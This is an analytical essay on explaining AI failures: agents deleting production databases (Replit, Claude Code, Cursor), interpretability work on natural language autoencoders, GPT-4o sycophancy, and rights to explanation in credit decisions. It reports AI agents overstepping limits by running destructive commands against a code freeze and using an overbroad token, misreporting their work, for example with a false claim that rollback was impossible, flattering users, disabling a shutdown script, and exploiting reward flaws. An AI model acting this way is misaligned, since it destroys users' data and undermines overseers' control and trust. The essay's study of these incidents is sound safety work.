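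After more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) reports that the project's instruction file contained the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent still ran a database push, a command that changes a database's structure to match the code and can delete data.

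Lemkin then asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent confirmed this and listed the instructions it had violated, as Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* recounts. When Lemkin pressed for an explanation, it wrote, "I saw empty database queries. I panicked instead of thinking." (The quotation is in Landymore, *AI-Powered Coding Assistant Deletes Company Database, Says Restoring It Is Impossible*.)

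The agent also wrote that rolling the database back to an earlier state would not work because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got his data back. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". The false claim could have harmed Lemkin more than the deletion did, because he might have believed it and stopped looking. In Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), he said that, knowing what he knew now, he would have challenged it.

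### Three answers to the same question

One can explain why the agent deleted the database by citing its confession, the commands it ran, or the permissions that let those commands reach live data.

| Answer | What it predicts | How the user can check it | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent panicked | Nothing definite | No practical way | None |
| The agent ran a push command after some queries came back empty | The same command would damage a copy of the database | Read the command log and try the command on a copy | Roll back to a point before the command, and require approval for such commands |
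| The agent could change the live database while developing the app | Any destructive mistake during development can destroy live data | Look up which database the agent is connected to | Give development its own database |

Much of the confession was true: the agent had deleted the data and broken the rules it listed. But Lemkin already knew both things and had included them in his question. The confession added only the claim that the agent had panicked, which doesn't help predict what it would do differently in another situation. An engineer could give "panic" some content by running the agent many times on a copy of the project, with and without surprising query results, and counting the destructive commands. That would test whether surprising results matter, but calling the effect "panic" would add nothing to the finding.

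The agent's confession included one definite prediction, that a rollback would fail, and that prediction was wrong. Apologizing also didn't make the agent more careful. Gizmodo's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* reports that on day 7 of the project the agent had called itself "lazy and deceptive" and apologized for doing what Lemkin had told it not to do. It deleted the database within about two days of that apology.

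The empty queries are a more promising clue. According to Analytics India Magazine, the agent wrote that it had seen an empty database and assumed the push would be safe. If the database held thousands of records, the queries may have looked in the wrong place, or the data may already have been gone, in which case the push didn't delete it. A log with times, commands and results would settle this. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders know about the push mainly from the agent's replies. Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, but that doesn't show which command did it.

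The explanation from permissions holds in either case. Lemkin had not realized that the version of the app he was experimenting with shared a database with the live version. With separate databases, the same command would have emptied a test copy, whether the agent ran it because of a misread result, a bad habit from training or an unlucky random draw. This answer is counterfactual, like the treasurer's link to the choir's own website, but the change is to the agent's surroundings instead of its input. Replit made that change. According to its current documentation, *Development and production*, the editor works on a development database while the published app uses a separate production one.

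This repair addresses only part of Lemkin's complaint: why the command destroyed live data rather than test data, but not why the agent ran it without asking first. SaaStr still objected that nothing on the platform could enforce a freeze. Replit's other remedy, a mode in which users can plan with the agent while it changes nothing, partly avoids the problem, but an agent that ignores instructions is still dangerous if somebody gives it access to live data for another task.

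### Why the question invites a confession

Lemkin's question stated what the agent had done and made clear that it was wrong. A language model continues the text it is given, and in human writing an accusation backed by evidence is often followed by an admission, an apology and an excuse. People who make terrible mistakes at work do write that they panicked. *Beyond bullshit* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) argues that chatbots lack the linguistic and moral abilities that a morally serious apology requires, and that their apologies echo what people say. Natalie Bidnick Andreas of the University of Texas at Austin makes a similar point about apparent deception in *Would AI Lie to You?* (Communications of the ACM). She thinks it is often just a reply that sounds appropriate to the prompt.

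The word "panicked" may still have been connected with what happened inside the model. Models can sometimes draw on their earlier internal activity, as the experiment with "bread" showed, but there is no public evidence that this agent did. An easy test would be to give a different model the conversation up to Lemkin's question and let it reply as the agent. If it also wrote about panicking, the transcript alone would be enough to produce the confession, since the second model never ran the commands.

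Asking for an apology may even make further mistakes more likely. Goedecke, a blogger who writes about working with language models, argues that a model's next reply tends to resemble its earlier ones, so a conversation full of admitted failures may lead to more failures. Lemkin's experience fits this, as does the remark in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) that chatbots often make another error after conceding a mistake. But these observations are weak evidence, because a hard task would produce both the apologies and the errors.

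Lemkin could have asked which commands the agent had run, in what order, on which database, and what each had returned. The model might still have got these things wrong, but he could have checked each item against the logs. Replit now recommends this kind of request to users who are unsure which database their app uses. The user asks the agent to list the five newest rows of the main table without changing anything, then compares them with the live app.

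### An agent with the record in view

An agent may be well placed to explain a failure when the relevant output is still in its conversation, because it can read hundreds of lines faster than the user can. Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club's online courses, benefited from this in February 2026, about an hour before the same agent deleted his database.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add a new website to the cloud set-up that already ran his course platform. Claude had advised keeping the two separate, but he wanted to save $5 to $10 a month. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, databases and other cloud resources. Terraform keeps a list of the resources it manages, called a state file, and creates anything in the plan that isn't on the list. Grigorev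 had a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one.

In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he expected Terraform to create five or six resources, but it began creating a hundred. He stopped the agent and asked, "Why are we creating so many resources?" It answered that Terraform had no record of any existing resources. The answer was correct and explained the number, and Grigorev could check it by looking for the state file. It also pointed to a fix, and he later moved the file to shared storage so that it no longer depended on one laptop. The question helped because the agent could answer it from Terraform's output, without having to explain its own motives.

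Grigorev told the agent to delete only the new duplicates and to show him a list first. Meanwhile, he copied his old Terraform folder to the new laptop. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the live platform, and he didn't notice. The agent then proposed "terraform destroy", a command that deletes everything listed in the state file, saying this would be "cleaner and simpler" than removing the duplicates one by one. Grigorev let it run the command. It deleted the platform's servers, its network and a database with two and a half years of student work, along with the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a hidden copy and restored it 24 hours later.

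The agent's reason for using the command was good as long as the state file listed only the duplicates, but by then the file also listed the live platform. Grigorev could have discovered this from a list of what the command was about to delete, but not by thinking harder about whether the reason was sensible.

The Fortune article *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) gives the root cause as a small set-up mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates but doesn't explain the deletion on its own, because the same command would have removed only the duplicates if the agent had not replaced the state file. A user who learned only about the laptop might fix where the file is stored but could still lose everything through one careless approval.

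Grigorev blames himself rather than Claude, and he added several safeguards. He switched on deletion protection, made backups that Terraform doesn't control, and gave the new website its own Terraform project. After the incident he also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He is skeptical of filters that block particular commands, and mentions a social media post about an agent that got around one by writing a script to delete the files. He thinks an agent should have no way to reach the production database, although he accepts some risk on a one-person project.

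### Checking the account against the record

Having the record in view doesn't guarantee that an agent reads it correctly. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a user who asked Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Because the folder didn't exist, moving the files destroyed them one after another. The agent then looked in the old folder, found it empty and reported that this stage was complete. Any incident report based on the agent's reading would have placed the files in the new folder, but the disk had no such folder. Vanlightly recommends that systems log each operation before carrying it out, so that people can reconstruct what happened without relying on the agent.

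In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself. He wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that it "produced a written confession enumerating the specific safety rules it had violated". This confession can be compared with another company's record.

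Railway, the hosting company whose servers held the database, published the request it had received. In the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send a deletion command. The token gave access to everything in the account, far more than the task needed. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used the programming interface, which carried out the command at once.

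The request confirms that the agent deleted the data. The design of the interface also explains an unrelated loss by another Railway customer, who asked for help after a deletion on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee explained that commands sent through the interface bypassed the 48-hour delay. A list of the rules Crane's agent had broken could not have explained that customer's loss. Railway recovered PocketOS's data and extended the delay to the interface. The delay protects customers from mistaken commands whether a person or an agent sends them.

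The request shows the command and the token, but not what led the agent to send it, so it doesn't support Abdelwahab's claim that the agent "decided" deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. Railway could fix the interface without knowing what led to the request, but the agent's developers would need to know that to make another deletion less likely.

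## A reply in the wrong language: finding the fault to fix

A developer who asks why a model produced a bad output usually wants to stop it from happening again, so she needs an answer that identifies something she can change. While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.6, early versions sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish or Arabic to prompts written entirely in English, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One of the conversations that ended in Russian was about suicide and self-harm, where a reply the user can't read could do real damage.

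### From the Russian word to the training data

The most immediate answer is that a Russian word was the most probable next token. If so, the switch was not an unlucky random draw. But the same kind of answer explains a correct reply in English, so it does little to explain the failure. The developer could block Russian words, but then the model could not reply in Russian to people who write in it.

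A second answer is that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers found this with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's internal state into an English description. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" in the user's message. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. The counterfactual answer "Without the vodka, it would have answered in English" was therefore false, although the stereotype linking vodka with Russians made it plausible.

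The researchers checked five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. With this answer, the developer could tell the model to reply in the language of the prompt, or try to suppress the representation. Either might stop the switches, but the model might still be guessing where its users came from.

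The third answer concerns training. The model seemed fixed on a foreign language even though almost nothing in the prompt suggested one, so the researchers suspected the examples of good answers used in a later phase of training. Perhaps someone had translated prompts into English and left the responses in the original language. A model can predict the language of such responses only by picking up faint traces of the writer's native language in the prompt, and training would strengthen whatever in the model did that. The researchers later found training data that matched this description. A developer can correct or delete the pairs, then train the model again.

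All three answers can be true because they describe successive stages of one causal chain. The faulty examples shaped the weights, the weights led the model to represent the user as Russian, and that representation made a Russian word probable. The training answer is the most useful to the developer because she can correct the faulty examples.

This explanation has not been fully tested. As with the spam filter, that would require training a second model without the suspect examples, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report doing. But they predicted a very odd kind of data before they found it, which is better evidence than an explanation fitted to data they already had. In another case from the paper, the model kept answering 48 although its own working gave 24. The researchers suspected that it had memorized problems with wrong answers, and the descriptions again helped them trace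 the behavior to the training data.

### Turning an internal state into English

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. In a natural language autoencoder, the compressed form is a short English text. The tool consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h from one layer of the original model, usually about two-thirds of the way through. The activation takes the place of a word in a fixed prompt for a description, and the verbalizer writes four or five snippets of text. The second, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It produces an estimate of h, written ĥ, from the description, without access to h or the original text.

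Plain copies of the model can't do this, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore create practice examples first, by cutting texts off at random points and asking Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's guess from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the guess.

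In the main phase of training, nobody supplies a correct description. The verbalizer writes one, the reconstructor turns it into ĥ, and the verbalizer earns a higher reward the smaller the squared distance |h − ĥ|². The reconstructor meanwhile adjusts its own weights to reduce that distance. The researchers measure success by

variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) ÷ (average of |h − h̄|²)

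where h̄ is the average activation over many texts. A score of 0 is no better than guessing h̄ every time, and 1 is perfect reconstruction. The practice examples alone bring the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the remaining squared error is 30 per cent of what guessing the average would leave.

This reward doesn't require the text to make sense, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers penalize the verbalizer for drifting from its initial style. They also tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

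Many of the descriptions' claims are still false. One description of a text on Korean historical records wrongly stated that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that the Opus 4.6 descriptions were accurate in 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme, 28 per cent of claims about named people or things, and 24 per cent of claims about details. Claims that recur over neighboring tokens are more often true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for recurring themes and distrust single details. The mentions of Russian recurred often enough to pass that test easily.

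### Identifying a state and saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a good reconstruction does not show that the description is a good explanation. They imagine a description whose first clause is that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and whose second is that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first clause may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second clause, or replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the reconstruction score.

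If the second clause does improve the reconstruction, it gets credit for bringing ĥ closer to h, and a false clause that brought ĥ equally close would get the same credit. In the language case, a description that mentions Russian could be accurate about what the state contains even if the state had no effect on the reply.

The Alignment Forum post reports an experiment that supports the objection. Its researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Claude wrote practice examples for both, giving its usual guesses for the first and following instructions to make every statement false for the second. After full training, the first explained 0.70 of the variance and the second 0.68. Another Claude model checked the descriptions against the texts and rated 7.6 per cent of the first autoencoder's claims as true, and 0.7 per cent of the second's. A description can thus be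 almost entirely false and still let the reconstructor approximate the original.

A few true words may account for most of this result. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about that word reached 0.67. The experiment also used little training data, and it tested claims about the text rather than about what a state does. Both autoencoders produced far fewer true claims than the one for Opus 4.6.

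Training does remove some useless wording. The researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every practice example, and the sentence had vanished from the descriptions after 12 per cent of the main training. The descriptions have a length limit, and a sentence that is the same for every activation wastes space. So a clause that survives training probably helps the reconstructor, but Šekrst and Geld argue that it can help without being true.

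They acknowledge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never treat the score as proof, and they criticize the publicity more sharply. Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Someone who has read only the announcement may take a description as the model's testimony about itself. Šekrst and Geld want researchers to report what identifies a state separately from what the state supposedly does, and to mark claims about what it does as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. They also want researchers to publish the error rate for claims that anyone can check, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for the rest.

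### Checks that do not depend on the score

The paper does contain interventions. In one, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme that began with someone seeing a carrot and having to grab it. At the end of that line, the description already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers took the difference,

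Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

The researchers then added a multiple of Δ to the model's own activation at the end of the first line. When the multiple was large enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". So the activation had some influence on the rhyme, but changing it did not give the model a coherent new plan.

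Since the edit contained the word "mouse", it may just have made that word more probable. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but a line of code in the model's instructions rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed only the word "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference. Odd answers became more common than when they steered with a random pattern. But the behavior was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

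Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could equally be a copy of the instructions or a disposition towards a certain output, because either would respond to the same intervention. The intervention shows that the state affects the choice of number, but doesn't settle whether to call it a belief.

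In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 and the model reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the sum beforehand, and an attribution graph confirmed this. For the language switches, the evidence consists of the champagne test, the pattern over five conversations and the training data. None of these intervenes on the state itself, so the claim that the representation of a Russian user caused the Russian reply is less secure than the claim that it preceded it. This matters less to the developer than to a scientist, because if training on corrected data stops the switches, the repair works even if the description was wrong about what the state did.

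Šekrst and Geld's objection is stronger when no such check exists. Researchers also use these autoencoders to look for signs that a model recognizes a safety test without saying so. These signs become more frequent when a scenario is more obviously a test, but an internal state that only tracked how artificial the prompt looked would produce the same pattern. Such descriptions are therefore the hardest to confirm by other means, even though confirming them matters most.

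### A chatbot that learned to please

A different fault appeared in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the fault by how the model was trained. Willison (2025), a blogger, likened the explanation to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality.

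OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple case with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight of the thumbs signal, then

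reward for candor = 0.8 + 0.5w

reward for flattery = 0.6 + 0.9w

Flattery scores higher than candor once w exceeds 0.5, even though the main signal favors candor as much as before and every rating may be sincere. In the language case, a developer could find and delete a defective example, but here the fault lies in how the signals combine, and there may be no defective example to find.

OpenAI presents all this as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company could find out which changes mattered by training versions with different combinations of them, but even three changes make eight combinations, and OpenAI doesn't describe running such an experiment.

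OpenAI could make the immediate repair without knowing the cause. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Knowing the cause matters more for the next update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post about the same episode, OpenAI promises to change the training itself.

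The company also had to explain why it had released the update. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. The trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it partly measured whether users liked the replies, and users can like flattery. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavioral problems block a release. These changes address the faulty review process, and would help even if the company were wrong about which reward had caused the sycophancy.

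### How much a developer needs to understand

Both faults showed up in behavior, and neither explanation required a complete account of what happened inside the model. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how networks work internally, argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that its field should accept such partial understanding. The team says it has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now judges its methods by their results on concrete tasks.

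The argument draws on the team's own disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which break an internal state down into a small number of features. The researchers spent much of 2024 on them and made the reconstructions more accurate, but couldn't say what a smaller error was good for. They learned more when they turned to tasks. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on these features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Likewise, a developer can't tell from a variance explained of 0.7 whether the description will help her find a fault.

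The team recommends starting with the simplest method that might work. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving mathematics problems. The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated that shutting down took priority, the model always complied, so they investigated no further. Nanda's (2025) talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* adds an example from Anthropic, where a simple adjustment to a model's activity worked better than more complex methods.

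One task the DeepMind team recommends is finding a goal that other researchers have trained a model to pursue and hide. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploited known flaws in the scoring of its replies. Without seeing the training data, AI auditors could identify the root cause with a natural language autoencoder, but not reliably with sparse autoencoders. By the pragmatic standard, this counts strongly in the tool's favor, despite the many false claims in its output. But when the auditors could search the part of the training data that described the flaws, searching alone worked well and adding the natural language autoencoder did not help.

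That result bears on the wrong-language case too. A search for training examples whose prompt and response were in different languages would probably have found the faulty pairs, along with many legitimate translation exercises. The descriptions may have given the researchers the idea, but the case does not show that they needed such an expensive tool.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of understanding networks fully. It argues that knowing the mechanism can make it much easier to find out what is going on, and that researchers are already finding simpler and more rigorously faithful accounts of parts of networks. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defends curiosity more broadly, doubting that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories. The DeepMind team agrees that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs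 and that some people should pursue it, but disagrees that the next researcher to join the field should. The team also wants ambitious work to meet the same test of usefulness.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply, claims that natural language autoencoders fail both as a way to understand models and as a practical tool, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the verbalizer's descriptions may be made up. The reply is largely right about understanding, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves say that the tool can't reveal the algorithms a model uses. But it is too harsh about practical use, because the descriptions did lead them to the faulty data.

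Success on a task can still be misleading. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It could do very well in a test but miss real deception. A developer who corrects the translated prompts faces a milder version of this problem. If the model then replies in English, she has fixed the fault she was asked about, but the model may still infer users' native languages from faint cues, and this could affect, say, which country's helpline it recommends. She can test for the effects she thinks of. A full account of the mechanism could also reveal the others, but nobody yet has one for a model of this size.

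## A refused phone contract: reasons a person can contest

A developer who learns why a model went wrong can retrain it, but a person a company rejects because of an automated score can only try to show that the score is wrong or change whatever lowered it. European law gives that person a right to an explanation for these purposes. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets that law for national courts, set out what the explanation must contain.

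The customer, whom the court calls CK, wanted a mobile phone contract in Austria at €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a company that sells credit ratings, had found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

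Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had equal weight in it. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this information insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet still told her nothing more, and the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK challenged that decision before Vienna's Administrative Court.

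The Vienna court saw clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet's information was false. The score it had given CK showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who said CK would need the data used about her, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said she would also need a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

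In 2022, the Vienna court asked the CJEU what information CK could demand and how far protecting trade secrets and other people's data could limit disclosure.

### What the court required

CK's right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that are made without human involvement and have legal or similarly serious effects. Dun & Bradstreet only supplied a score, and the operator refused the contract. But in an earlier case about the scoring company SCHUFA, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the CJEU held that a score counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

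The CJEU interpreted the right in light of its purpose. The GDPR lets people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. CK was therefore entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

A company therefore can't meet its duty with a mechanistic answer that merely hands over a complex formula or describes every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse, and the customer must be able to tell which of her data it used. The CJEU added that, for a profile like CK's, the Vienna judges could accept a counterfactual answer, which states how far different data would have changed the result. It did not make this form of answer compulsory.

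The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, so a plausible account of a calculation that nobody used for the refusal would not be enough. If the Vienna court confirms that the real profile differed from the reported one, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the difference.

### Who gets to see the formula

Austrian law generally denied people access when disclosure would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that a country may not settle the matter in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides whether the customer may see all of it or only part. The same applies to other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list. A company can't use secrecy to justify telling the customer nothing.

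CK needs an explanation short enough to act on. The formula fails as that explanation, but under this arrangement a judge with an expert's help can use it and the other scores to check whether the short explanation is true. However, CK depends on somebody else to do the checking, and the process is slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favor and the CJEU's judgment, which only sent the case back to Vienna.

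### A score of 460

An invented example shows how the possible answers differ. Suppose an operator calculates

score = 300 + 0.01 × yearly income in euros − 40 × missed payments

and accepts anyone who scores at least 500. An applicant with an income of €24,000 and two missed payments scores 300 + 240 − 80 = 460, so the operator refuses her. She asks why.

| Answer | What she can do with it | What it doesn't tell her |
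|---|---|---|
| The formula, her figures and the pass mark | Calculate the effect of any correction or change | Whether the operator really used this formula |
| The main factors were your income and missed payments | Check both entries for mistakes | How much either would have to change |
| With one missed payment fewer, you would have scored 500 and passed | Contest a payment recorded as missed by mistake | What else counted |
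| With an income of €28,000, you would have scored 500 and passed | Report income the operator overlooked, or apply again after a raise | What else counted |

This formula is simple enough to be the best answer for many people, since they can derive both counterfactual answers from it. The CJEU's objection was to complex formulas, and the applicant could not work by hand through a scoring model with hundreds of inputs.

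The order of the main factors depends on whom the operator compares her with. Someone with an income of €30,000 and no missed payments scores 600. Compared with that person, she loses 60 points for income and 80 for missed payments. Someone with €36,000 and one missed payment scores 620, and compared with that person, she loses 120 points for income and 40 for missed payments. Both rankings are correct, so the operator has to choose a comparison, and it could choose the one that makes its decision look best.

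She can use the counterfactual answers to tell which mistakes are worth contesting. If the operator recorded her income as €1,000 less than it is, correcting it raises her score to 470 and she still fails. If it recorded one of the two missed payments by mistake, correcting that gets her the contract. If she really missed both, the answer about missed payments is little help until the operator stops counting old ones, though she can still try to raise her income.

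A true counterfactual answer can also leave out a factor that the person might contest. Suppose the formula really starts from 340 and subtracts 40 points from everyone in her postal district. Her score is still 460. One missed payment fewer would still have got her the contract, and so would an income of €28,000, so the operator could truthfully give her either answer without mentioning her address. But she would also have passed if she had lived elsewhere, and she might have good grounds to object to losing points for her address. The CJEU's requirement that people can tell which of their data a company used therefore matters as much as the permission to answer with a counterfactual.

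### Whether the factors should count

None of the four answers gives a justifying reason for using income or missed payments at all. The formula shows that a missed payment takes away as many points as €4,000 of income adds, but it doesn't justify that weighting. The operator could defend counting missed payments with evidence, for example that customers who had missed payments elsewhere more often failed to pay their phone bills. Its case for counting income looks weaker. The contract costs €120 a year, half a per cent of the applicant's income, so affordability alone hardly explains why she would need another €4,000.

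Evidence that a factor predicts unpaid bills may not settle whether using it is fair. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, imagines a bank that refuses her a mortgage because she has no long-term loan history. The bank may count loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing, or because it correlates with wealth. The second reason is arguably less fair and could entrench existing inequality. In both cases, the counterfactual answer would be that she would have got the mortgage with a longer loan history.

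The applicant can therefore contest her refusal by arguing either that the operator applied its rule to wrong data or that the rule is bad. The counterfactual answers help her with the first argument. The second requires evidence about other customers, which she doesn't have.

### Credit notices in the United States

American law takes a simpler approach. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons. The lender cannot just say that it followed its internal standards or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score (for example, "You scored 460 and needed 500"), according to the wording a contributor quotes on BankersOnline.

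Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the regulation, the stated reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. The regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, but the Bureau thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

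If a lender used the invented formula, a notice listing "income" and "missed payments" could therefore suffice. The applicant would know where to look for mistakes, but not that €28,000 would have been enough. The duty doesn't depend on automation. In one of the CFPB's examples, a lender tells someone that it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy. That already counts as a refusal, whether a person or a program made the decision.

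According to an August 2026 copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a lender must also give the reason it actually used, rather than tick the closest one on a sample form. For example, if it considers only references from banks, it must write "insufficient bank references" instead of the broader "insufficient credit references".

The CFPB had also told lenders, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), that using a complex, hard-to-interpret algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. A later circular dealt with the misuse of sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

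The CFPB withdrew 67 documents that day because it now prefers not to issue guidance, and it may reinstate some of them. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the CFPB did not dispute the documents' content. The duty comes from Regulation B, which the withdrawal did not change. A lender that can't tell which factors its model scored still can't write an accurate notice, even though the CFPB has withdrawn the circular in which it warned lenders of this.

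### Article 86 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has since created a second right to explanation, set out on the European Commission's page *Article 86*. A person can ask the deployer, the organization that uses an AI system, to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The Act must list the system as high-risk, and the decision must significantly affect her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as the leasing industry association Leaseurope notes.

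Under Article 86, CK would put her question to the phone operator, whereas her GDPR case was against Dun & Bradstreet. The article also covers decisions an employee makes with an AI system's help, where the GDPR may not apply. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it might have added little to CK's case. Like the GDPR, it doesn't expressly require anyone to justify the factors.

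It is harder to tell when people can start using the right. Austria's social ministry told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026 (Sozialministerium, 2025). A week before that date, the European Parliament and Council's amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect and postponed the rules that classify AI systems as high-risk and set the main duties for them. For the uses on the list, including credit scoring, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027.

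The amending law doesn't postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act. The article still follows the general starting date of 2 August 2026, so on paper the right already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk doesn't apply yet. The amended text doesn't settle whether the right has any effect before that rule applies in December 2027. A company could argue that it has none, and a refused customer could reply that lawmakers changed many dates but left this one alone.

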